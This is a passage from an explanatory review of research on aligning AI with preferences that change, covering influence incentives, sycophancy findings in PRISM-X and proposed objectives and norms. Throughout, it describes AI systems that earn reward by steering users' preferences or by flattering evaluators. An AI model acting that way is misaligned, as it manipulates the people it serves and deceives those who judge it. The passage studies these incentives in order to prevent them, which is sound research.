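Now suppose that Bob has worked in a warehouse since leaving school and has never heard that he could train as a nurse while earning a wage. At each step, the AI system can tell him about nursing or leave him alone. At first he doesn't want to hear about nursing, and he rates being told about it at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once he has heard about it, he becomes keen and rates further information at 100 and being left alone at −100. His interest fades if the system stops mentioning it.

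Every number is the same as before, so the best policies are too. Under real-time reward, the system tells him about nursing if its horizon is three steps or more. Under final reward, it tells him at any horizon. Under initial reward, it never mentions nursing.

Optimizing initial reward protected Bob from conspiracy theories, but here it keeps him from learning about a career he might love. Optimizing real-time or final reward turned him into a conspiracy theorist, but here it widens his choices. Most people would want the system to act differently in the two stories. No objective that uses only the states, actions, probabilities and ratings can make it do so, because these are identical in both stories.

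Carroll and colleagues make the same point with the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want to do until she has started. Many people would say that Diana knows better once she is energetic, but others would call the nudge paternalistic.

A more detailed model could distinguish the two stories by recording whether the information is true, whether Bob could have ended the conversation, and whether he looked into nursing himself. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on incomplete descriptions, but they doubt that designers could identify and measure everything relevant in the settings where people actually use AI systems. Even with a complete record, someone would still have to decide how much each detail should matter.

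One of the three views of informing is that information leaves values unchanged. Its supporters would separate beliefs from wants and score both stories by what Bob would want if he knew the facts. This works well if conspiracy theories appeal to him only because he believes them. Carroll and colleagues agree that it seems strange to count a changed belief as a changed reward function, but current methods can rarely separate the two. Scoring by true beliefs is also a moral choice, although an easy one to defend. The method doesn't help if Bob knows all about nursing and his wants change only when he spends time with nurses.

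People who think alternatives change what we want would ask why natural Bob rated nursing −100. His low rating is a poor reason to keep quiet if he gave up on a career long ago because it seemed impossible, but a good reason if he simply dislikes hospitals.

Those who emphasise initiative would ask how Bob got from one state to the other. The model can't express this directly. Its reward functions score the AI's actions, so Bob can rate being told about nursing, but he can't separately rate becoming someone who wants to be a nurse. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions evaluate the change itself, which would help represent autonomy.

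### Whether trained systems find these incentives

The DR-MDP shows what behavior training would reward, but a real system might never discover that behavior. Researchers first looked at recommenders. Carroll et al. (2022) trained a system to learn simulated users' preferences, and how those preferences changed, from the users' histories. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) were also concerned that a recommender could get more reward by changing its users. Simulated users change in whatever way the programmer has chosen, so results from them can't show how common the problem is. Carroll et al. (2024) still considered it an open question whether recommenders in real use discover harmful ways to influence users over the long term.

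They thought the theory fitted two known behaviors of deployed systems, clickbait in recommenders and sycophancy in chatbots, where the chatbot tells users what they want to hear. Both raise approval or engagement in the short term, but neither proves that the systems changed what people wanted.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, using ratings that 1,500 people in 75 countries had given to chatbot replies about two years earlier. One version learned from everyone's ratings together. The other also learned a separate code for each person, which it could use to adapt its replies to that person.

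The researchers then invited back people from the original group, and 530 of them, from 52 countries, took part. Each talked to four models without knowing which was which: the two fine-tuned versions, the original model, and one that received a written description of the user. They talked about a subject of their choice, their values, a controversial topic and their emotional well-being.

People preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two. But fine-tuning also made the models wordier, more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues warn that people reward these traits in short trials, even though the traits may be harmful in the long term.

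This is good evidence that training on real people's ratings can strengthen traits that give a system more influence over them, but weaker evidence of an influence incentive in Carroll and colleagues' sense. The training used a fixed set of old ratings, so the model could not learn by trial and error how to change anyone. It may have become sycophantic simply because people already liked sycophancy. A system that keeps training on feedback from the people it talks to would have more opportunity to learn that changing them leads to better feedback.

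### Whether elicited preferences hold still

A fixed target can also fail if people change without an AI's influence. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues tested this with choices about who should receive a kidney. In each session, participants compared 60 pairs of imaginary patients. The patients differed in eight ways, including how many years of life they would gain, how long they had waited, how many children depended on them and how much they used to drink. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered so that participants were less likely to remember the pairs.

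Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, which were spread over up to two weeks. On average, they departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair between 6 and 20 per cent of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight details favoured the same patient, and less so when the details were evenly split.

People can give inconsistent answers even if their preferences haven't changed. In the standard choice model used in RLHF, someone whose scores for the options are fixed will still sometimes pick the one she likes less. She does so about 20 per cent of the time if her scores for two patients differ by 1.4, and about 6 per cent of the time if they differ by 2.75. Participants were also less consistent on pairs that their other answers suggest they found nearly equal, which fits this explanation.

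Other results are harder to explain with fixed scores. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session. The models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the link was weak (a correlation of −0.12). Random slips should cause about as much disagreement after one day as after ten, unless people also become more careless over time.

The researchers divided participants by how steady their answers and their fitted models were. A personalised AI model's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unsteady on both measures than for the 147 who were steady on both. When they trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, its predictions for the unsteady group grew reliably worse with time in three of four tests.

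The choices don't show why people changed. Many of the steadier participants came to rely on fewer details as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, as Hoeffler and Ariely's participants seem to have done with unpleasant noises. Or they may have been tired and looked for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, and that designers need people's reasons as well as their choices to tell the two kinds apart.

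No AI system tried to inform or persuade these people between sessions, so the changes in their answers give a rough baseline for measuring an AI system's influence. If 10 per cent of answers would have changed anyway, a 10 per cent change after a month with a chatbot is no evidence of influence. But the study covered only two weeks, the choices were hypothetical, and the people who dropped out may have been less consistent than those who stayed.

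*PRISM-X* covers a longer period, but its evidence is less direct. The 530 participants still preferred models trained on ratings from two years earlier, so at least some of what people had liked then was still popular. However, adapting a model to each person's own old ratings made it only slightly more popular than training it on everyone's ratings together. This may be because individual tastes had changed, because people mostly like the same things, or because each person had given too few ratings for the model to learn much about them.

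### Teaching people to answer as the algorithm expects

Elicited preferences also depend on how developers ask for them. Every RLHF algorithm assumes some rule that connects what people want with the answers they give, and researchers usually try to find a rule that fits people better. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead changed how they asked, to try to make people's answers fit the assumed rule.

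Their participants compared short stretches of driving in a game. Each move subtracted one point, each coin added one point, and reaching the goal added 50. Suppose the goal is six moves away. One car makes three moves away from it and collects two coins. The other makes three moves straight towards it.

| Rule for comparing the drives | Car that collects coins | Car that heads for the goal | Preferred car |
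|---|---|---|---|
| Points earned so far ("partial return") | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 | The coin collector |
| Points lost compared with the best possible play ("regret") | 44 − 40 = 4 | 44 − 44 = 0 | The one heading for the goal |

The best possible total is 50 − 6, or 44. The coin collector is now nine moves from the goal, so its total can be at most −1 + 50 − 9, or 40. Two people who want the same things from the game can therefore give opposite answers. If a person judges by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return, the algorithm will wrongly conclude that coins are worth little to that person, or that driving towards the goal is worth something in itself.

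The researchers tried showing people the relevant figures, training them to use one of the rules, and changing only the wording of the question. The figures and the training each brought answers closely into line with whichever rule the researchers had chosen. Rewording the question had clear effects only for some rules in some settings. When trained participants had to apply their training to a new task, those taught one of the rules no longer followed it, perhaps because the exercise was too tiring.

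Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they want to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. That is easy to believe in a game with fixed points, but it would be harder to guarantee for Mira. If a developer trained her to rate careers by what they had brought her so far rather than by how wisely she had chosen, she might start to think about her life that way. The method could also make a value learner look more accurate than it is, because people would have learned to give answers that fit its assumptions.

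People sometimes adjust their answers without being trained to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who believed they were teaching an AI system overrode their own judgement so that it would learn the norms they wanted.

### When a fixed target is good enough

A fixed reward function remains accurate if the person's preferences are stable and the AI can't influence them. Carroll and colleagues call a person's reward function "uninfluenceable" if it would develop the same way under any AI policy as it would if the AI did nothing. Such a reward function can still change for other reasons, so it must also be stable. Both conditions may nearly hold over a short period, on a familiar matter. For example, an assistant that books Mira's usual train is unlikely to go wrong because her values have changed.

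A fixed target can also work when preferences change, as long as the same policy is best under every reward function the person might end up with. Job C, for example, is Mira's best option whenever her weight on pay is below three quarters. If a month of conversations moved that weight from 0.4 to 0.7, job C would still be best, so the system could use either weight and give her the same advice.

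Sometimes the best advice would change, but following the old advice would be only a small mistake. Without job C, a system that measured Mira's weight on pay at 0.5 would recommend job A. If the weight then fell to 0.3, job B would be better by her new standards, but only by 0.1 points. If it fell to zero, job B would be better by a full point.

Developers can test whether an assistant changes users' preferences by randomly assigning some people to use it and others to go without, measuring everyone's preferences before and after, and comparing how the two groups change. They can then work out whether the differences would alter any recommendation. The comparison shows the assistant's average effect on a group, but not its effect on a particular user, because nobody can observe how that user would have changed without it. Opposite effects on different people could also cancel out in the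 average, so developers would need to compare how much the changes vary within each group.

The approximation is least safe when someone spends months discussing unfamiliar choices with an assistant whose training depends on their approval. Better measurement alone won't solve the problem in such cases. Even if the designer knew every reward function a person could have and how each action would change the one they have, as Carroll and colleagues assume, the designer would still have to decide which version of Bob the system should serve.

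## Proposals for aligning AI with preferences that change

Some researchers have looked for a better way to combine the ratings of different Bobs. Others would limit how a system may change Bob, or judge its conduct by the norms of its role. A useful test of these proposals is whether they let an AI system tell people about alternatives without rewarding the system for steering them. A proposal fails if its system never mentions nursing to Bob, or if the system scores higher the more firmly he believes in conspiracy theories.

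### Five more ways to add up the ratings

Carroll and colleagues compare five objectives besides real-time, initial and final reward. In the table, R(aₜ; θ) is again Bob's rating of the action at step *t* from cognitive state θ, θₜ is his actual state at that step, and Σₜ sums over the steps. When chance plays a part, the system maximises the expected total.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Idea behind it |
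|---|---|---|
| Natural-shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ if the AI does nothing) × R(aₜ; θ) | People change without AI too, so rate each step as they would have rated it then |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σₜ R(aₜ; θₜ), using only policies that leave the probabilities of θ₁, θ₂, θ₃, … as they would be if the AI did nothing | It is safe to please people once the system can't influence them |
| Myopic reward | R(aₜ; θₜ) at each step, ignoring later steps | A system that ignores the future has no reason to shape it |
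| Privileged reward | Σₜ R(aₜ; θ*) | One state, θ*, is the right one to judge from |
| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability (ParetoUD) | No single total, but two conditions that the policy must meet | Act only in ways that leave no version of the person worse off |

Under natural-shifts reward, the best plan is to leave Bob alone, because without the system he would have stayed uninterested in conspiracy theories. This objective also reduces lock-in. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, he would lose interest after a single step without the system, so the objective uses a believer's ratings only for the first step. The best plan is then to show him one more conspiracy theory and stop, whereas under initial reward it was to keep showing them.

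In the nursing version of the story, the system still says nothing, because Bob would never have heard of nursing without it. Suppose instead that a colleague might have got him interested by some later step, with probability *p*. Telling him about nursing at that step scores 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), and keeping quiet scores −100*p* + 10(1 − *p*), so telling him is better once *p* is above about 0.35. The system can therefore score better by passing on news that he would quite likely have heard anyway, but not by offering news that only it can provide.

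The same calculation applies to conspiracy theories. If Bob's friends had a 40 per cent chance of converting him by a given step, the system would do better to show him the theories itself. Natural-shifts reward also works badly for Derek, the reluctant poet. He would have gone on wanting to be a poet if left alone, so the system would push him into a life he hates and keep him there.

Constrained real-time reward forbids any influence on the user's cognitive state. That state includes beliefs, so on a strict reading the assistant couldn't even correct Mira's mistake about job B's holidays. Exempting beliefs would require a reliable way to separate them from wants. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only optimal policy under this objective is to do nothing.

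A myopic system would not show conspiracy theories to natural Bob, because it would immediately lose 100 points. But it would keep showing them to a Bob who already believed them. It would also have no reason to tell someone an unwelcome fact that they would later be glad to know, or to ask a question whose answer would not help it advise them until next week.

Privileged reward works in both of Bob's stories if the designer judges conspiracy theories by natural Bob's ratings and news about nursing by keen Bob's. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this objective when the designer chooses well. One example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which aims for what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. But the result depends on which ratings the designer chooses as θ*, and the system keeps using them whatever Bob later says. If the designer chooses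 keen Bob's, every mention of nursing earns 100 points, even after the actual Bob has heard enough and asked the system to stop.

### Why unanimity often permits only inaction

ParetoUD tries to avoid choosing between versions of a person by requiring all of them to agree. A policy is unambiguously desirable if, for every cognitive state θ that the person could reach,

expected Σₜ R(aₜ; θ) under the policy ≥ expected Σₜ R(aₜ; θ) if the AI does nothing.

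The policy must also be Pareto efficient among those that pass, meaning no other passing policy is better for one version of the person and at least as good for all the rest. Influence is acceptable as long as no version objects. Carroll and colleagues designed the objective this way because the purpose of some systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, is to influence people.

Suppose the system has three steps and shows Bob conspiracy theories in *k* of them. Natural Bob rates the result at 30 − 110*k*, and influenced Bob rates it at −300 + 200*k*. Natural Bob's rating falls below 30 if *k* is above zero, so only inaction passes, even though influenced Bob's rating would rise by 200 points with each conspiracy theory. The numbers are the same in the nursing story, so the system never mentions nursing either.

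This happens whenever doing nothing is the single best plan for even one version of the person, because any other plan leaves that version worse off. The more ways a person could change, the more likely such a version exists. The rule also counts versions the person could become only if the system behaved badly.

Mira's choice shows how easily a veto can arise. Without an assistant, she takes job A. If *w* is her weight on pay, she rates job A at 4 + 4*w* and job C at 7. If an assistant tells her about job C and she takes it, every version of her is at least as well off as long as *w* can't rise above 0.75. But suppose a month of flattery about her earning power could raise *w* to 0.8. That version of Mira would rate job A at 7.2, above job C, so even an honest assistant that would never flatter her could not mention job C.

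None of the five objectives reliably passes the test. ParetoUD comes closest to removing the reward for steering people's preferences, but it keeps people uninformed. If doing nothing is the only option that passes, Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers reconsider whether to build the system at all. This is sensible for a system that spreads conspiracy theories, but it would also rule out most careers advice.

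### Removing the reward for changing someone

In 2022, Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed path-specific objectives, which take account of how an action leads to reward. Carroll and colleagues group this proposal with natural-shifts reward because both rely on what people would have wanted without the system.

Suppose a job site earns a point whenever Mira opens an advertisement. A suggestion can lead to a click by two causal paths:

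- suggestion → what Mira sees → click
- suggestion → what Mira wants → what she clicks on later

Ordinary training rewards both paths. A path-specific objective treats Mira's preferences as a delicate part of the world that the system should not use as a means to reward, and it counts only the reward from the first path. To calculate that reward, the trainer estimates what Mira would click on if she saw the site's suggestions but her preferences had developed as they would have without the site.

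Suppose Mira would normally open 30 of every 100 advertisements for jobs that offer a lot of independence. After a month of reading the site's articles praising independence, she opens 60. Ordinary training credits the site with all 60 clicks, which rewards it for publishing the articles. A path-specific objective credits the site with 30 clicks whether or not it published them.

Removing the incentive to change Mira's preferences does not prevent the change, because articles the site publishes for other reasons might still change her. The method therefore suits preferences that are hard to shift by accident. The trainer also has to estimate what she would have wanted without the site, which nobody can observe.

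Designers can reward an assistant for the effects it has through a user's beliefs, but not for those it has through her preferences. The assistant then gets credit for telling Mira about job C, which scores 7 to job A's 6 by the weights she would have had without the conversation. It gets no extra credit if the conversation also makes her care more about free time. This comes closer than any of Carroll and colleagues' objectives to rewarding information without rewarding steering. However, the score would have to depend on what job C is really like, or the assistant could raise it by lying about the job.

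The method is harder to apply to the assistant's remark about independence. If Mira gave independence no weight beforehand, job A scores 6 and job B scores 5.5 under her old weights. An assistant that led her to choose B would lose half a point, so it would do better to keep quiet. If she had always given independence a weight of 0.2 but hadn't known how much each job offered, A scores 5.2 and B scores 6.2, so leading her to choose B with the same remark would gain the assistant a point. The designer has to decide whether Mira's values changed before knowing whether to reward the assistant for speaking.

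### Limits on how an AI changes people

In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and try to regulate that influence. They divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and abstract values. Their proposed system tries to increase its estimate of the person's well-being using only policies that satisfy five constraints.

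The model also separates the AI's actions from how designers have it present options and ask for feedback. If Mira keeps choosing whichever job appears first, evaluators can ask whether the trained system or the page layout put that job first.

The first constraint, inner coherence, limits conflict between the layers:

Σₜ γᵗ D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε.

D measures how much the layers conflict at step *t*, given the person's circumstances and beliefs, *s*. If γ is below 1, later conflict counts for less. ε is the most total conflict the designers will tolerate.

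Kanwal and Tran suggest several ways to measure disagreement. The simplest counts the pairs of options that two layers rank in opposite orders. Suppose Mira's immediate wants rank the jobs A, C, B, while her values rank them C, B, A. The layers disagree on two pairs, A and C, and A and B, so D is 2. If the disagreement lasts for three steps and γ is 0.9, the total is 2 + 1.8 + 1.62, or 5.42, and a limit of 5 would rule the policy out.

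A person can become more coherent by giving up what she cares about. Elster's fox has no inner conflict once he stops wanting the grapes. Kanwal and Tran want systems to help people bring their choices into line with their deeper commitments, but the formula gives the same score if people give up those commitments instead. The formula can also discourage a system from informing people, because mentioning independence may create a conflict between Mira's values and her wish for more money. Someone working towards a value she doesn't yet fully grasp, as Callard describes, may live with such a conflict for years.

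### Approval from a self the AI has shaped

Reflective endorsement requires that the person should not regret what happened:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε.

Here τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is the person's cognitive state at the end, and D measures how dissatisfied she is at that point. D is high if she would have preferred another readily available course. Unlike final reward, the constraint does not reward the system for winning more approval than the constraint requires.

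The obvious objection is that a system can satisfy the constraint by shaping the person who gives the approval. Bob's ratings make this objection easy to test. Let D be the number of points by which Bob, as he is at the end, rates the best available course above the actual one.

| What the system does in three steps | Bob at the end | His rating of what happened | His rating of the best alternative | D |
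|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone throughout | Natural | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Shows him conspiracy theories throughout | Influenced | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Shows him two, then leaves him alone | Natural | −190 | 30 | 220 |

The constraint rules out a system that converts Bob and then lets him recover, but permits one that keeps him converted. Kanwal and Tran raise a similar objection to ordinary preference satisfaction, which can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they come to want. They don't directly answer the same objection to reflective endorsement, but other parts of their proposal partly address it.

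The system's goal includes objective aspects of a good life, so a contented conspiracy theorist does not necessarily count as doing well. However, the system has to estimate his well-being from his behaviour, feedback and words, which it observes after he has adopted the conspiracy theory.

Kanwal and Tran also mention asking for endorsement over a period instead of at a single moment. If that period began before the first conspiracy theory, natural Bob would object, since he rates three of them at −300. But he would object just as strongly to hearing about nursing.

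The third constraint, bounded influence, answers the objection more directly. It compares the person's average preferences under the AI's policy with those under a baseline policy. If Δₜ is the distance between them at step *t*, then

Σₜ Δₜ ≤ B, and Δₜ ≤ δ at every step.

The baseline can be a human adviser instead of inaction, such as a human tutor for a tutoring system or, for Mira's assistant, a good careers counsellor, who would certainly mention independence. This makes the constraint much less restrictive than constrained real-time reward, but designers have to decide which human adviser to use as the baseline. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is a poor one when addiction or discrimination is already shaping how someone's preferences change.

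The formula has other weaknesses. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on speed, but it limits how far Mira can be from the baseline, however slowly she got there. The formula also adds up these distances over time, so a permanent change counts for more than a passing one. Suppose B is 1 and δ is 0.2. If the assistant permanently raises the weight Mira gives independence by 0.05, the total reaches B after 20 steps. A rise of 0.2 that lasts four steps adds only 0.8. Designers who want to protect people from brief manipulation but let them keep values they have grown into would need a different formula.

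Epistemic integrity, the fourth constraint, requires that the expected error in each belief that feeds into a person's preferences should not grow:

expected error(bₜ₊₁) ≤ error(bₜ).

The constraint covers mistakes of fact, not moral disagreements. Kanwal and Tran cite earlier research finding that inaccurate folk theories can shape what students want from their education, and that correcting those theories changes what they want. The constraint distinguishes between Bob's two stories because conspiracy theories make his beliefs less accurate, while facts about nursing make them more accurate.

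Selective truth still passes, so the assistant could steer Mira to either job by mentioning only independence or only security.

Under the last constraint, empowerment under uncertainty, a system should protect a person's future options when it is unsure what she wants. Researchers often measure empowerment in bits of information, by how much a person's actions determine what happens next. If Mira knows about two jobs and can have either, she has log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Telling her about job C raises this to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. This gives the assistant a positive reason to mention alternatives, whichever job she takes. But telling her about a hundred unsuitable jobs would raise the figure further, and Kanwal and Tran give no formula for weighing options by how much they matter to her.

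Together, the constraints meet the test better than any one of them alone. Accuracy and empowerment favour telling people about alternatives, while the limit on influence caps how far the system can steer them. But if a slightly keener Mira would give higher ratings, and those ratings raise the system's estimate of her well-being, the system still gains by making her keener until it reaches the limit. Kanwal and Tran call their model a sketch. They leave the measures, limits and baseline open, and report no trial of a system that follows the model.

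### Judging an assistant by its role

Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of what is best for someone whose preferences change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take up this idea and propose aligning an AI system with the standards of its role, such as tutor or general assistant, instead of with its user's preferences.

Their argument depends on why preferences change. Aiming for informed preferences works when someone changes her mind through learning, but it doesn't settle which preferences to follow when they change in other ways. Her preferences may drift, as when she gradually loses interest in travel for no particular reason. She may also change them deliberately, for example by practising an art to appreciate it better.

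Another option is to treat the person as a series of selves and combine those selves' preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that someone would then have to decide how much weight to give each self. They add that this ignores the practical unity of a life, since a person is more than a collection of moments.

An assistant that follows the standards of its role doesn't have to work out which self is right. On their account, a good assistant:

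- is open about how little it knows of a person's values, and doesn't assume that what she wanted in one setting holds in another;
- helps with hard choices by informing her, without claiming to know which option is best;
- gives her values priority over a passing request where the two conflict, and leaves her free to explore, reflect, change on purpose or even drift, without manipulating her;
- respects other people, so it may try to dissuade someone who wants to hurt another person in anger, and may refuse to help.

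Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already works more like this than its usual description suggests. Developers typically ask raters whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they would like it for themselves. The ratings are then evidence about a standard, which is the real target. They still think an ordinary reward function is good enough for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one value against another.

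In Mira's case, a trainer could score the assistant on whether it described all three jobs accurately, mentioned the main considerations and put no pressure on her. Her eventual choice would not affect the score, so the assistant would gain nothing by steering her towards A, B or C. It would also lose points if it left out job C. This passes the test better than any objective that adds up her ratings, because the reward does not depend on what she comes to want.

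The incentive remains, because someone has to judge whether the assistant met the standard. A persuasive assistant may impress the judge without informing Mira, and a judge who doesn't know that job C exists won't notice that the assistant left it out. But an assistant that gains by impressing a trained judge threatens users' values less than one that gains by changing the users, particularly if the judge can check its answers against independent facts.

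The standard must also specify which influences are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want assistants to support "normatively acceptable" kinds of change, but this doesn't resolve the hardest cases. Knowing whether a change came from drift or volition doesn't resolve them either, because a chatbot may cause the drift, and someone may deliberately set out to want less because she has few options. Lang's proposal that adviser and user work out together whether the user's values have changed could be one norm of the role.

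### Who sets the norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that everyone affected by an AI system should negotiate and agree on the norms it follows. They don't want one powerful system to maximise humanity's combined preferences, because it would have to compare how much different people gain and lose, and it would give enormous power to whoever built it. They prefer many systems, each with norms suited to its purpose. For example, a therapy chatbot could have more freedom to challenge a user's outlook than a careers assistant.

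Majority rule is not always the right way to agree on the rules an AI system should follow. If most raters don't notice a particular form of discrimination, a system trained on their average judgement will probably reproduce it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people a decision affects most, who often know the most about its effects. They also discuss contractualism, the view that a rule is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject it. An employer might want a careers assistant to favour whoever pays, but job seekers could reasonably reject that rule.

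Developers currently write most of these norms. OpenAI publishes a "model spec" and Anthropic a "constitution", which set out goals, prohibitions and ways to resolve conflicts. Anthropic has also experimented with collecting principles from the public. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, warn that values set by a developer could pull different communities towards a single set of norms. In an extension of their mathematical model, this happens even when people have little influence on one another. They suggest that varying the principles by context may help.

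### Whether the norms can change

Most of Tomašev and colleagues' paper concerns personal assistants that learn each user's values. The model represents a user's values as a point, V, and the assistant's estimate of them as another, M. A third point, E, stands for the values that best fit current social conditions. At each step:

- M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V, as the assistant learns about the user.
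- V moves a fraction α of the way towards M, as the assistant draws the user back towards her past values.
- V also moves a fraction *w* of the way towards E, as the user learns from the world around her.

The full model adds the influence of other people and small random changes. Without these, if E moves at a steady speed *v*, the user ends up trailing it by a constant distance:

lag = *v*(α + λ) / (λ*w*).

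With the paper's default speed of 0.002 and *w* of 0.05, the results are as follows.

| Assistant | α | λ | User's lag behind E | Assistant's lag behind the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no influence | 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Has some influence and learns slowly | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Has strong influence and learns slowly | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Has strong influence and learns quickly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.004 |

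The assistant's lag behind the user, *v*/λ, doesn't depend on how much it influences her, so she can't detect the problem by asking how well it understands her. An assistant that holds her far back can seem as well matched to her as one that has no effect, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap.

These results follow from the model's assumptions and are not evidence about real users. The modelled assistant can only pull people towards their past, so more pull unsurprisingly means more lag. It also never tells anyone anything new, whereas an assistant that informed people well might increase *w*, the rate at which they learn from the world. In the table's second row, doubling *w* to 0.1 would bring the lag back to 0.04, cancelling the effect of the assistant's pull.

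Tomašev and colleagues propose "adaptive alignment", in which the assistant's pull weakens when the user has fallen behind and returns once she has caught up:

rate of change of α = −ηα‖V − E‖² + κ(α_target − α).

‖V − E‖ is the user's distance from E, η sets how strongly that distance weakens the pull, and κ sets how quickly the pull returns to its target. In a simulation of a sudden change in social conditions, a pull that varied in this way released a user whom a fixed pull had trapped. It worked better when the assistant also learned faster during the change, because otherwise its outdated estimate drew the user back afterwards. Tomašev and colleagues add that very rapid learning could make a real system swing back and forth.

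To use this rule, the assistant must know E, the values that fit current conditions. The model assumes that E always moves in the right direction. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that it might not, for example if a society were abandoning human rights protections. Holding people to their earlier values would then help them, but adaptive alignment would make the assistant do so less strongly. Somebody has to judge whether a social change is an improvement before deciding whether an assistant should help people adapt to it.

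Norms may also depend on what assistants do to their users. In another version of the model, E moves partly towards the population's average values, as institutions respond to what people want. If κ_E is the strength of that response, norms change at a speed of

*v* / (1 + (κ_E / *w*)(1 + α/λ)).

If κ_E equals *w*, then compared with their speed if institutions ignored public opinion, norms change half as fast when assistants have no influence and a third as fast when α equals λ. Assistants that slow changes in their users' preferences therefore also slow changes in the norms those users help to set.

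The norms of the assistant's own role could become hard to change in a similar way. People who have relied for years on assistants that follow one set of norms may approve of those norms partly because of the assistants, much as influenced Bob approves of what influenced him. A body that revises the norms could guard against this by including people who use different assistants or none, and comparing their judgements with those of regular users. It should also hear from people who objected to the norms before everyone got used to them.
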